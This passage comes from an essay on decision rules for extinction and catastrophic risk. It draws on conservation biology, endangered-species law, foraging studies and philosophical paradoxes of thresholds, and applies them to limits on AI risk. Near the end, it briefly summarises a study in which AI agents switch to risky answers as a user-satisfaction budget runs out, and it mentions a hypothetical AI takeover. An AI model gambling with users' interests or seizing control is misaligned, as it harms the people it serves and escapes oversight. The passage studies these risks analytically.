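The last figure is absurd, mainly because the model leaves out the fact that animals breed faster when there are few of them and food is plentiful. Flather and colleagues found the same problem in real studies, where one published data set implied a minimum population of more than a billion rough-legged hawks.

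The trend matters even more than the limit. The herd's risk over a century is 0.5 percent if it tends to grow by 2 percent a year, but 25 percent if it tends to shrink by 2 percent a year. Morris and colleagues recommend at least ten yearly counts, but with this much variation, estimating the trend to within 2 percentage points would take almost 400 years of counts.

Their handbook also gives an example of what a calculation can miss. Knowlton's cactus grows at one known site in New Mexico, where a botanist counted the plants in ten plots over 11 years. Based on those counts, the probability that the plants would ever decline from 323 to 10 is 14 in a million. The counts exclude an eleventh plot because poachers had dug up every cactus in it. Morris and colleagues note that the low figure assumes nobody poaches the rest.

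Flather and colleagues compared nine estimates of the minimum viable population of grizzly bears, all adjusted to the same survival standard, which ranged from 395 to 44,259. They reject other researchers' proposal of 5,000 adults as a minimum for any species, because population size alone is a poor guide to extinction risk. For example, Australia's brush-tailed rock wallabies number in the tens of thousands and are in steady decline, while Puerto Rican parrots have been increasing with at most about a hundred adults.

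Both groups of researchers think the method is better at comparing options than at certifying that a species is safe. One early analysis compared protecting loggerhead turtle hatchlings on beaches with keeping older turtles out of fishing trawls, and its results helped bring in laws on trawling. An estimate of the total probability of extinction could have been badly wrong without changing which option the analysis favoured, much as Köhler argued about buildings.

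### The Red List

The International Union for Conservation of Nature, or IUCN, publishes the Red List, which sorts species by their danger of extinction. By 2025 it covered 172,620 species, of which 48,646 were threatened, according to *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (2026). A species can qualify as threatened through a steep decline, a small range or a small population. It can also qualify through its calculated probability of extinction, for which IUCN (2024) uses these thresholds:

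| Category | Probability of extinction | Equivalent constant risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered | at least 50% in 10 years or three generations | 6.7% |
| Endangered | at least 20% in 20 years or five generations | 1.1% |
| Vulnerable | at least 10% in 100 years | 0.1% |

Where the table gives a choice of periods, the longer one applies, up to 100 years. The last column uses the period given in years. Shaffer's standard corresponds to an extinction risk of 0.001 percent a year, about one-hundredth of the threshold for Vulnerable.

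The generation rule can put two species with the same yearly risk in different categories. Suppose an elephant species and a mouse species each have a 0.92 percent chance of dying out in any year. If an elephant generation is 25 years, the elephant's risk over three generations is 50 percent, so it is Critically Endangered. The mouse's risk over 20 years is 17 percent, which is too low even for Endangered, so it is only Vulnerable. The difference has a reason, because slow breeders take longer to recover, but a law that banned all harm to Critically Endangered species would protect the elephant and not the mouse.

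### A law that put species first

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 came close to giving species lexical priority. Section 7 requires federal agencies to ensure that nothing they do, fund or permit is likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species. That year a biologist discovered the snail darter, a small fish, in a stretch of Tennessee river that a nearly finished federal dam was about to flood. The Supreme Court stopped the dam in *TVA v. Hill* (1978), holding that Congress had intended "to halt and reverse the trend toward species extinction, whatever the cost".

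Congress limited that reading within months by creating the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the God Squad, which can exempt a project if at least five members agree. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the committee must find that there is no reasonable alternative, that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action, that the project matters regionally or nationally, and that nobody has made irreversible commitments to it in the meantime.

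In 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tennessee dam. Its members concluded that the dam was not worth even the cost of finishing it, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gave the same answer as the absolute rule. Congress then exempted the dam in a spending bill. The fish survived because biologists moved some to other rivers and found more elsewhere, and the government took it off the endangered list in 2022. In 2025 the Yale biologist Thomas Near and his colleagues reported that the snail darter was a population of a more widespread fish and had never been a separate species. Under an absolute rule, the dispute depended on whether the fish was a separate species, although that could hardly have changed how much it was worth.

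Clashes like this one have been rare. Federal wildlife agencies usually find that a project doesn't threaten a species, or suggest a change that removes the threat. Regulations require the change to be "economically and technologically feasible", so agencies consider cost long before anyone needs an exemption. Before 2026 the committee had granted only two exemptions, in 1979 and 1992. The Sierra Club's *Trump Uses “God Squad” to Slash Endangered Species Protections* adds that in both cases the decision was later withdrawn or became unnecessary.

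The latest exemption is much broader, covering oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico, including leases issued through 2029. The Gulf is home to the Rice's whale, of which about 51 remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). In 2025 the federal fisheries agency concluded that the oil and gas programme was likely to jeopardise the whale because ships could strike it. It also identified an alternative that relied on technology to avoid such strikes. Under the ordinary test, an available alternative rules out an exemption.

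But the Act also has a national security clause, under which the committee "shall" grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary. Nobody had used the clause before. The Secretary argued that lawsuits over wildlife could halt production and harm military readiness. On 31 March 2026 the committee met, voted and approved the exemption in 15 minutes, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts*. Members generally thought they had no power to refuse. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the exemption, replies in *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* that the Act had not led to the denial of any drilling permit in the Gulf.

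Courts have not yet decided whether the exemption is legal. Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*, report that a Maryland judge dismissed an older case about the whale because the exemption had made it moot. On 23 November a judge in Washington dismissed a challenge to the exemption itself because it belonged in an appeals court, where other cases are pending. *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (2026) notes that the exemption order keeps some existing protective measures.

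The Act gives species absolute priority over money, and the security clause gives national security absolute priority over species, so no one has to compare the gain in security with the danger to the whale. A government that gave absolute priority to preventing AI catastrophe could well end up in the same position, since national security is also a likely reason for wanting an exemption from limits on AI.

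### The safe minimum standard

In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup argued that society should keep a safe minimum of any living resource that it could not restore after losing it. Another economist, Richard Bishop, developed this in 1978 into a rule that society should preserve an endangered species unless the social cost is unacceptably large. The rule reverses the usual burden of proof, because a developer has to show that saving the species costs too much, and nobody has to prove what the species is worth.

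Bishop first defended the rule with minimax reasoning, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Suppose saving a plant costs 1 and an epidemic would cost 100. If the plant is known to contain a cure but the epidemic may never come, the most society can lose is 1 with the plant and 100 without it, so minimax favours saving the plant. If the epidemic is certain to come but the plant may not contain a cure, the most society can lose is 101 with the plant, because it may pay for a useless plant and still suffer the epidemic, and 100 without it. Minimax then favours letting the plant die out. Bishop and Richard Ready published this reversal in 1991. Minimising expected cost avoids the reversal, because in both cases it means saving the plant if there is more than a 1 percent chance that the epidemic will come and the plant will cure it.

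The more common objection is that the rule depends entirely on which costs count as "unacceptable". If a government will pay $20 million to save a species but not $21 million, it has put a price on the species without explaining how it chose the figure. A fixed cost ceiling also ignores how much safety the money buys. The same government would spend $19 million to raise one species' chance of survival from 98 to 99 percent but refuse to spend $21 million to raise another's from 10 to 90 percent. The British test of gross disproportion is better in this respect because it compares the cost of a precaution with its benefit.

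The standard is still useful when people know fairly well what it costs to protect a species but know very little about its value. Many species are cheap to protect, and a presumption in favour of saving them lets people decide to do so without a long argument about their value.

### Triage and Noah's Ark

A presumption in favour of every species does not help an agency that cannot afford to save them all. Conservation triage means spending a limited budget where it does the most good, even if this leaves some species to die out. In *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998) the economist Martin Weitzman imagined Noah with too small an ark and derived a ranking for deciding which species to take:

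R = (D + U) · ΔP / C

D is how distinctive the species is, U is its direct value to people, ΔP is the increase in its probability of survival and C is the cost.

Suppose an agency has $10 million. It could spend it all on one nearly extinct species and raise its chance of survival from 5 to 25 percent. Or it could spend $2 million on each of five less endangered species and raise each one's chance from 60 to 90 percent. The first plan saves 0.2 species on average, and the second saves 1.5. An agency that always helped the most endangered species first would choose the first plan. Under Weitzman's ranking, the nearly extinct species would have to be worth at least seven and a half times as much as each of the others to justify that choice.

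*Optimal Allocation of Resources among Threatened Species* (Joseph, Maloney and Possingham, 2009) tested a similar formula on 32 threatened species in New Zealand. With the same budget, an agency could fund projects for 16 species if it valued them all equally, but only 11 if it gave extra weight to the more valuable ones. Ranking species only by value or only by degree of threat was less efficient. *Conservation Triage or Injurious Neglect in Endangered Species Recovery* (Gerber, 2016) found that the United States government spent less than a quarter of the $1.21 billion a year that recovery plans for 1,125 species required. Some species received more than their plans called for and kept declining. Moving only that surplus would have fully funded the plans of more than 180 other species.

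Critics of triage worry that it gives governments an excuse to keep budgets small, and that experts will give up on species that could have recovered, as they could easily have done with the Puerto Rican parrot. Both are good reasons to be careful with estimates of ΔP, but anyone with a fixed budget still has to choose which species to fund, even if they don't call it triage.

An agency responsible for a thousand species can lose a few and still do well on average, but humanity has no other species to fall back on. Human extinction is therefore a much larger loss, which increases D + U, but this is no reason to leave out ΔP and C.

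### Hungry birds

Animals face the risk of death every day, and biologists have tested whether they choose food in a way that minimises it. Imagine a small bird that can feed ten more times before dark. One feeder always gives three seeds. The other gives none or six, with equal chances. Both average 30 seeds over the ten visits, but the bird's chance of surviving the night depends on how many it needs:

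| Seeds needed by dark | Survival with the constant feeder | Survival with the variable feeder |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 100% | 62% |
| 33 | 0% | 38% |

*The Logic of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Preferences* (David Stephens, 1981) set out the energy-budget rule, which says that a bird should choose a feeder with a constant supply if it expects to get enough food to survive, and one with a variable supply if it expects to fall short. This is Roy's rule from the section on portfolio choice, with starvation as the disaster.

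The best-known evidence comes from yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. Caraco, Martindale and Whittam (1980), in *An Empirical Demonstration of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Preferences*, let captive birds choose between a constant number of seeds and a variable number with the same mean. The birds preferred the constant number when they had gone without food for an hour and then got seeds fast enough to cover their daily needs. They preferred the variable number when they had gone without food for four hours and then got seeds too slowly to meet those needs. Caraco and other colleagues later produced the same switch by changing only the temperature. The juncos preferred constant food at 19°C and variable food at 1°C, when they burn much more energy to keep warm.

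Later evidence supports the energy-budget rule much less consistently. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) reviewed 59 studies of 28 species. When the amount of food varied, animals mostly avoided the variable option or showed no preference, and only some switched when they were hungry. When the waiting time varied instead, animals nearly always preferred the variable option, whether or not they were short of food, which the rule does not explain. Kacelnik and Bateson suggest that these preferences arise partly from how animals remember quantities, because the error in a memory grows with the size of the quantity. *Triumphs and Trials of the Risk Paradigm* (Kacelnik and El Mouden, 2013) again found weak support for the rule.

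One of the more striking results in its favour comes from pea plants. Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016), in *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, split each plant's roots between two pots with the same average supply of nutrients, constant in one and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was too low for them to do well, and more in the constant pot when it was high.

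Experiments on juncos suggest that some animals gamble when caution would mean starvation. The experiments don't show that animals usually base their choices on avoiding death, and the reviews suggest that animals often don't.

### Seeds that wait

An annual desert plant that sprouts in a dry year dies without leaving any seeds, so in many species some seeds stay dormant in the soil until a later year. Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means accepting a lower average yield in return for less variation from year to year.

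Suppose a sprouted seed produces 10 new seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and 90 percent of dormant seeds survive each year. If a fraction g sprouts, the number of seeds grows by these factors:

- Wet year: 10g + 0.9(1 − g)
- Dry year: 0.9(1 − g)

Over two years, one wet and one dry, a plant type that starts with 1,000 seeds ends up as follows:

| Share that sprouts | Wet-year factor | Dry-year factor | Average factor | Seeds after two years |
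|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 810 |
| 45% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 2,470 |
| 90% | 9.09 | 0.09 | 4.59 | 820 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

The type with the highest average dies out because yearly growth factors multiply, so a single zero wipes out the population. The geometric mean, which for two years is the square root of the product of the two years' factors, predicts long-run success. It is highest, at 1.57, when 45 percent of the seeds sprout. Keeping every seed dormant is the safest choice in a dry year, but a type that always did so would shrink by 10 percent a year until nothing was left.

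The geometric mean has something in common with lexical priority. If every seed sprouts and dry years have any chance at all of occurring, even one in a million, the long-run geometric mean is zero. The remedy is cheap, though. If the probability of a dry year is r, the best share to keep dormant is

r · 10 / (10 − 0.9), or about 1.1r

If the chance of a dry year is one in a million, the plant should hold back about one seed in a million. This sacrifice gets smaller as a dry year becomes less likely, unlike a sacrifice under lexical priority.

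The geometric mean works as a guide here because a plant can hold back a small part of its seed as insurance. If it could only sprout all of its seeds or none, sprouting none would have the higher geometric mean, and the plant type would dwindle away to avoid a one in a million risk. That would be a terrible choice over a century, because sprouting every seed would almost certainly multiply them tenfold each year. Deciding whether to deploy one very powerful AI system everywhere is closer to an all-or-none choice, so the geometric mean is a poor guide to it.

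There is good field evidence for bet-hedging. *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals* (Venable, 2007) used 22 years of records on ten plant species in the Sonoran Desert. Species whose yields varied more from year to year kept a larger share of their seeds dormant, as the theory predicts.

### Survival against reproduction

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and survival matters only as far as it helps with that. Evolution has therefore not given every animal an instinct to put survival first.

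In a hypothetical example, cautious birds have a 90 percent chance of surviving each year and raise an average of 0.1 young that live to breed, so their numbers stay level (0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0). Bold birds have a 50 percent chance of surviving but raise 0.7 young, so their numbers grow by 20 percent a year (0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2). If the two types start in equal numbers, the bold birds outnumber the cautious ones six to one after ten years, even though each bold bird is five times as likely to die in any year.

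Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, all die after their first mating season. In most species the trade-off between reproduction and survival is less drastic, and biologists have measured it by giving parents more work. In *Increased Daily Work Precipitates Natural Death in the Kestrel*, Daan, Deerenberg and Dijkstra (1996) added two chicks to some kestrels' nests and later collected reports of dead parents. Of the dead birds that had raised extra chicks, 60 percent had died before the end of the first winter, compared with 29 percent of those that had raised a normal or smaller brood.

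## Dividing, repeating and ignoring small risks

Conservation biologists attach a time period to every limit on extinction risk, because a herd that is safe for 50 years may well die out within 1,000. Limits on AI risk need a period too, and also a unit, since a limit could apply to a single experiment, a company, a country or the whole world. Changing the unit or the period can change what a survival-first rule permits without making anyone safer.

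### A thousand small projects

Suppose a government permits any project whose chance of ending humanity is below one in 10,000. A thousand independent projects apply, each with a risk of one in 100,000, and all of them pass easily. The chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 = 0.995 percent

or about a hundred times the limit. The government would have rejected a single project that dangerous, so a developer who has one could try splitting it into a thousand applications.

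Splitting causes trouble when a rule has a threshold. It makes no difference under expected utility. If the future is worth 125 years of consumption, as in the first section's example, the expected loss from the projects is about 1.2 years of consumption, whether the government adds up a thousand small losses or calculates one large one. Splitting makes no difference under lexical priority either, but only because that rule rejects even one such project if there is a safer alternative.

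The same problem arises with bonds. Suppose two bonds each have an independent 4 percent chance of default. A fund manager whose limit is a 5 percent chance of loss can put all her money in either one. If she puts half in each, the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 percent, which exceeds her limit. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. Value-at-Risk fails the requirement that the risk of a combined holding never exceed the sum of the separate risks.

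Forbidding the mixture is a mistake for the fund manager. If a bond in default still pays back 30 percent, a single bond gives her a 4 percent chance of losing 70 percent of her money. With the mixture she has a 7.68 percent chance of losing 35 percent, but only a 0.16 percent chance of losing 70 percent. The average loss is 2.8 percent either way. Conditional Value-at-Risk, the average loss over the worst 5 percent of cases, is 36 percent for the mixture and 56 percent for a single bond.

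When projects could each cause extinction, it is a mistake to permit them one at a time. A second dangerous project adds to the risk from the first instead of diluting it, because either one can destroy everything. People should care about the probability that at least one of them does.

### Permitted singly, forbidden together

Moral philosophers met the same problem when studying absolute prohibitions. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) asks what someone who thinks it always wrong to kill an innocent person should do when innocence is uncertain. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, perhaps intentionally, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Someone who accepts the prohibition could allow the shot if the chance that he is innocent is below some threshold. But suppose there are two such skiers, and for each the chance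 of innocence is just below the threshold. The rule then permits shooting either one but forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above the threshold.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extends the argument to every theory that gives one consideration lexical priority over another. A priority that applies at any probability above zero forbids nearly everything, and one that applies only at certainty almost never matters. A threshold in between violates Huemer's principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", on which doing both A and B is acceptable if A is acceptable whether or not you do B, and B whether or not you do A. The principle doesn't cover a bomb that is safe if someone cuts either the red wire or the blue one but explodes if they cut both, because cutting one wire is acceptable only if they leave the other alone.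 Whether each of the thousand projects is acceptable doesn't depend on the others in this way.

Thresholds can also block good actions. Huemer imagines a donor who ranks artistic masterpieces above any amount of poverty relief, provided the chance of producing one exceeds a threshold. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has slightly less than the required chance. Under this rule, the donor should make a single $20,000 gift to support both artists but should reject each $10,000 gift if considering them separately, because only their combined chance exceeds the threshold. Similarly, a society that ignored small changes in risk could turn down a thousand cheap safety measures one at a time, even if together they would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point.

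The obvious reply is to apply the threshold to the combined risk of everything a person does. Huemer objects with an example about criminal trials. Suppose the permitted chance of punishing an innocent person is 1 percent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is no more than one in 100,000. If a million convictions are all at that limit, courts will punish about ten innocent people. The chance of punishing at least one is then far above 1 percent, so the rule forbids the whole justice system. If the threshold covers everyone's acts, each conviction also raises the standard of proof for the next. If it covers only a juror's own acts, someone who convicted a doubtful defendant last year needs stronger evidence this year than a fellow juror who did not.

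Adding up the risks works better for extinction than for trials. Most people accept that a large justice system will sometimes punish the innocent, because the alternative is to punish nobody, but hardly anyone would accept a million projects that together made extinction nearly certain, however safe each one looked. The problem of the two jurors remains, though. If projects use up a shared allowance of risk in the order they apply, the government will have to refuse the last one even if it is the most valuable and the least dangerous.

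Another reply is to cap the risk to each individual, so that a million trials are acceptable as long as no single defendant runs too high a risk of wrongful punishment. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a just war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by bombing one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, and killing its million inhabitants. A cap of 10 percent per person forbids the shooting but permits the bombing, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10 percent risk.

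Extinction cannot produce that result, because everyone dies together and each person's risk equals the total risk. For the same reason, a per-person cap does not solve the splitting problem. Huemer notes that two acts can still jointly exceed the cap if they endanger the same person. He thinks such cases are less common than risks to different people, but acts that risk extinction always endanger the same people.

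*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2017) defends lexical priority by using more of decision theory than critics of the view do. A later thesis, *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018), traces the problem to the formal structure that critics attribute to lexical theories. It keeps most of the usual axioms but allows violations of continuity, which permits the lists of utilities described in the section on lexical priority. These lists add small risks together correctly, but alone they would forbid even the drive to the pharmacy, so Lee-Stronach leaves very improbable outcomes out of the calculation.

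### Risks too small to count

The usual way to avoid lexical fanaticism is to set a de minimis threshold and treat any probability below it as zero. A society that ignores risks below one in 10 million no longer has to give up 80 percent of its income to fight a risk of one in a trillion.

Whether people may ignore a small risk under a threshold rule depends on how they describe it. Martin Smith imagines someone deciding whether to give a friend with a headache one of 10 million identical pills, all painkillers except for one that is poisoned. If the rule lets people ignore any risk below one in 5 million, this person may ignore the poison. If ten pills are poisoned, the chance of handing one over is one in a million, which the person has to take seriously. But if the person instead lists ten separate outcomes, one for each poisoned pill, each has a chance of one in 10 million, so the rule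 allows ignoring them all.

Grouping equally bad outcomes makes the ten pills count as one outcome if each kills one person. But if the first kills one person, the second two and so on up to ten, they are ten different outcomes again, and the more dangerous pile is the one he may use. Describing outcomes as finely as possible also fails, because each harmless pill then has a chance of one in 10 million too, so he ignores every possible outcome and has nothing left to calculate with.

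Even a large risk can be divided into outcomes unlikely enough to ignore. In another of Smith's examples, a visitor to a quarantine ward has an 80 percent chance of catching a disease within an hour. Divided equally among 3,600 seconds, that is about 0.02 percent for each second, and the seconds can be divided too. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. If that chance is divided equally among every combination of day and 300 possible causes, each of the roughly 1.1 million combinations has a chance of about one in 11 million. A government that ignores any outcome less likely than one in 10 million could then ignore the entire 10 percent risk.

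Björn Lundgren and Stefánsson make this complaint in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, arguing that the principle can even require people to ignore someone's certain death if each possible way of dying is improbable enough. They think versions that avoid this are too demanding for people with limited time and information. Petra Kosonen, in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps*, objects that people who round small probabilities to zero violate independence and can be led through trades that leave them worse off.

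A firm that ignores risks below 1 percent can make choices that conflict over time. For example, it might face a 1.5 percent risk of ruin if a coin lands heads and no risk if it lands tails, and own insurance that would remove the risk. Before the toss, its overall risk is 0.75 percent, which it ignores, so it would sell the insurance for a penny. If the coin lands heads, the risk rises to 1.5 percent, and the firm would pay a great deal to buy the insurance back.

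Lee-Stronach suggests ignoring an outcome only if it is very unlikely compared with the most likely outcome of the same action, so an action's outcomes can't all be ignored at once. But Smith shows that the results still depend on how the outcomes are described, because someone can leave one outcome whole and divide the others until each part is very unlikely compared with it. Smith's own threshold uses abnormality, which does not shrink when an outcome is divided.

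New evidence can also raise an ignored risk above the threshold. Suppose an AI system has a 99 percent chance of working as planned, a 0.99 percent chance of failing harmlessly and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer with a threshold of 0.1 percent ignores the catastrophe. If a test then shows that the system is not working as planned, the chance of catastrophe rises to 1 percent, ten times the threshold. Smith points out that a model that leaves out ignored outcomes, as Lee-Stronach's does, cannot restore them because it has no record of them.

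A de minimis threshold is reasonable as a way to save time. If avoiding extinction is worth 125 years of consumption, removing a one-in-a-billion risk of it is worth about four seconds of consumption, too little to justify a meeting about it. The threshold only works if analysts add up the risks from all routes to the same catastrophe before comparing the total with it, and keep the small risks on file in case the evidence changes. Used this way, the threshold follows from a judgement about what removing the risk is worth, so it cannot fix a rule that excludes such judgements.

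### Surviving for ever

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If it stays at h, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − h)^n

which falls towards zero as n grows, however small h is. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and a chance of about one in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. At 0.2 percent it would do much worse over any of these periods. But its chance of surviving for ever is zero in both cases, so the two hazard rates tie.

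Catastrophe is certain eventually under every policy with a constant hazard, so all such policies have the same list of expected utilities, (−1, 0). Lexical priority therefore gives no reason to prefer a hazard of 0.1 percent a year to one of 50 percent. Expected utility still favors the lower hazard if it counts the years before the catastrophe, because humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years at the lower rate and two at the higher.

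A finite period breaks the tie, but the choice of period can then determine the decision. For example, a cautious policy might carry a risk of 0.5 percent a year indefinitely, while a bold policy carries 3 percent a year for ten years and 0.01 percent a year after that, perhaps because society uses AI to build better defences.

| Period | Chance of surviving, cautious policy | Chance of surviving, bold policy |
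|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| 10 years | 95.1% | 73.7% |
| 100 years | 60.6% | 73.1% |
| 1,000 years | 0.7% | 66.8% |
| For ever | 0% | 0% |

Lexical priority favours the cautious policy for any period up to 61 years and the bold one for any longer finite period. Many people alive today have fewer than 61 years left, so the choice between the policies depends largely on how much later generations count. Anyone who sets the period has to answer that question, which lexical priority seemed to make unnecessary.

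The chance of surviving for ever is above zero if the hazard falls fast enough. If the hazard is 1 percent this year and halves every year, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 98 percent. If it falls more slowly, to a half of 1 percent in the second year, a third of 1 percent in the third and so on, the yearly risks add up without limit and the chance is zero. The same is true of any constant hazard, however small, so over an infinite period lexical priority assigns no value to lowering the hazard to a small constant level.

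### Comparing survival year by year

Kirk avoids the tie by comparing policies one period at a time. His "continuation–performance decomposition" gives each strategy two entries, in lexical order:

- its chances of surviving past period 1, period 2, period 3 and so on
- its expected payoff, given that failure never happens

As the section on lexical priority explained, Kirk's three assumptions do not put survival first, but someone could still adopt the ranking for its own sake.

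Kirk's ranking puts a hazard of 0.1 percent a year above one of 0.2 percent, because the lower hazard already gives a better chance of survival in the first period. But Kirk sets the payoff to minus infinity if the chance of surviving for ever is zero, as it is under any constant hazard. Suppose two policies both carry a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and people prosper under one and live in misery under the other. Their chances of survival are equal in every period and both payoffs are minus infinity, so the ranking treats the policies as equally good.

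Kirk also claims that ordinary utility approaches the ranking as the penalty for failure grows, but two policies are a counterexample. One has no risk in the first period and is certain to cause extinction in the second. The other has a 1 percent risk in the first period and none afterwards. Kirk's ranking favours the policy that ends in extinction because it is safer in the first period.

The penalty is M · L, where M grows without limit and L is a weighted sum of the chances of having failed by each period. The weights are 1/2 for period 1, 1/4 for period 2, 1/8 for period 3 and so on. L is 0.5 for the policy that ends in certain extinction and 0.01 for the policy with a 1 percent risk. Once M is large enough, the second policy ranks higher. This is the opposite of Kirk's ranking, so the claimed equivalence fails.

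Kirk accepts that there are coherent alternatives, but they have to give up one of three requirements: that rescaling the payoffs never changes the ranking, that small changes in survival or payoff never make the evaluation jump, and that even the smallest advantage in survival wins. Bounded utility gives up the first. Threshold rules give up the third, which seems a small loss because that requirement lets even a negligible difference in survival settle the choice.

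### An insurer that never pays a dividend

In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a related fault in the theory of insurance. Actuaries judged an insurer by its chance of ever being ruined. De Finetti objected that an insurer trying to minimise that chance should never pay a dividend, because dividends reduce its reserve against losses. Its reserve would grow without end and its owners would get nothing.

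He proposed maximising the expected value of the dividends paid before ruin, with later dividends discounted. In the simple case he analysed, the best plan is to keep a reserve up to a set barrier and pay out everything above it. Ruin is then certain, because the reserve can never grow past the barrier and a long enough run of losses will eventually exhaust it.

Suppose an insurer starts with a reserve of 9, gains 1 in 60 percent of years and loses 1 in the other 40 percent. If it never pays a dividend, its chance of ever going bankrupt is (0.4/0.6)^9, or 2.6 percent. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the best dividend barrier is 9, meaning the insurer pays out anything above that level. It then lasts about 517 years on average, and its dividends are worth 19.7 to its owners today. Most owners would happily choose this plan, even though its chance of surviving forever is zero, the same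 as if the insurer went bankrupt tomorrow.

A limit on the chance of ruin is less extreme than minimising it. Snow (1985), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, starts from such a limit and uses it to justify utility functions. The exponential function gives a simple version. A gambler with wealth w who wants at most a probability δ of ever going broke should accept a bet with payoff X only if

E[exp(−kX)] ≤ 1, where k = ln(1/δ)/w

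Someone with a wealth of 100 who limits her chance of ruin to 5 percent should accept a bet to win or lose 10 only if her chance of winning is at least 57.4 percent. She can then take any number of such independent bets and keep her overall chance of ruin within 5 percent. She can't evade the rule by splitting a large bet into smaller independent ones, because a combination of acceptable independent bets is also acceptable.

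The limit holds because favourable bets tend to build up her wealth, which makes later losses less dangerous. An insurer's profits build up its reserve in the same way. Humanity has no reserve that could absorb an extinction, so taking one AI risk and surviving does not make the next one safer unless people use what they gained to lower the hazard.

### When time is running out

A fixed end date can also distort decisions. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study AI agents that have to stop when they run out of some resource. In their example, the resource is a user's satisfaction, and the conversation ends if it reaches zero. The agent can do one of three things each round:

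| Action | Effect on satisfaction | Average | Average with 10 left and one round to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average. But if only 10 units of satisfaction remain, the agent cannot lose more than 10, so a loss of 100 is no worse than a loss of 20. With one round to go, it picks the extreme answer. With the same goal but thousands of rounds to go, it would do better to start by asking for detail, since a steady gain of 1 cannot end the conversation.

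Governments that minimise risk up to a fixed date would have a similar problem. If the date is 2050, then in 2049 the rule gives no reason to object to an AI system that will become dangerous in 2051.

### Choosing a unit and a period

A risk limit is most defensible when it applies to the total risk that a decision-maker can influence. For a national government, that includes the risk from every project it permits and any danger its policies create abroad. People threatened by extinction have no reason to care which project causes it, and nobody can lower the total by relabelling one project as several. Monthly limits for each AI company, which a later section examines, divide the risk by both firm and date, so they also need a limit on the total risk from all companies over a longer period.

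Dividing a risk limit among projects is fine if the total is set first, as it was when aviation regulators divided one permitted rate among about a hundred kinds of fault. Equal shares are simple but wasteful if some projects are worth far more than others. A government could instead charge each project in proportion to its risk. This would favour the projects with the most benefit for the risk they add, and would remove the advantage of applying early. Huemer's own solution also scales with risk. If a violation that is certain to happen has weight W, a violation with probability p has weight p · W. Unlike lexical priority, this requires W to be finite.

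The period should be long enough to include the harm that today's decision could cause, and it should move forward each year so that there is never a last year. It should not include risks that people have already survived. If a laboratory ran a dangerous experiment last year and nothing happened, that danger is over, and counting it against this year's allowance would make nobody safer. Future repetitions do count, so a government that plans to approve the same experiment every year for a century should judge the whole plan. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent comes to 9.5 percent over the century.

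Governments can change such plans as they learn more. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) note in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* that risk over several periods raises questions that risk over one period does not, partly because information arrives along the way. This favours assessing risk over a short period for decisions that people can reverse, such as granting a one-year licence, and over a long period for decisions they cannot, such as publicly releasing a model's weights.

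A rolling limit on extinction risk still allows a large cumulative risk. At 1 percent per century, the chance of extinction within 10,000 years is 63 percent. To prevent that, a government would have to keep tightening the limit, and how fast it should do so depends on what extra safety costs at the time.

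## Maximising the chance of an acceptable future

Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Maxipok principle, anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. The principle has no risk limit and no end date. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb and acknowledged that people have moral aims besides preventing such catastrophes.

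Human extinction and existential catastrophe do not always coincide. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine an AI that takes over and creates a nearly worthless future but keeps some humans alive, as people do with giant pandas. That would be an existential catastrophe, as would a permanent world dictatorship. If AI wiped out humanity but built a splendid civilisation of its own, the outcome might count as OK.

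### The size of the future

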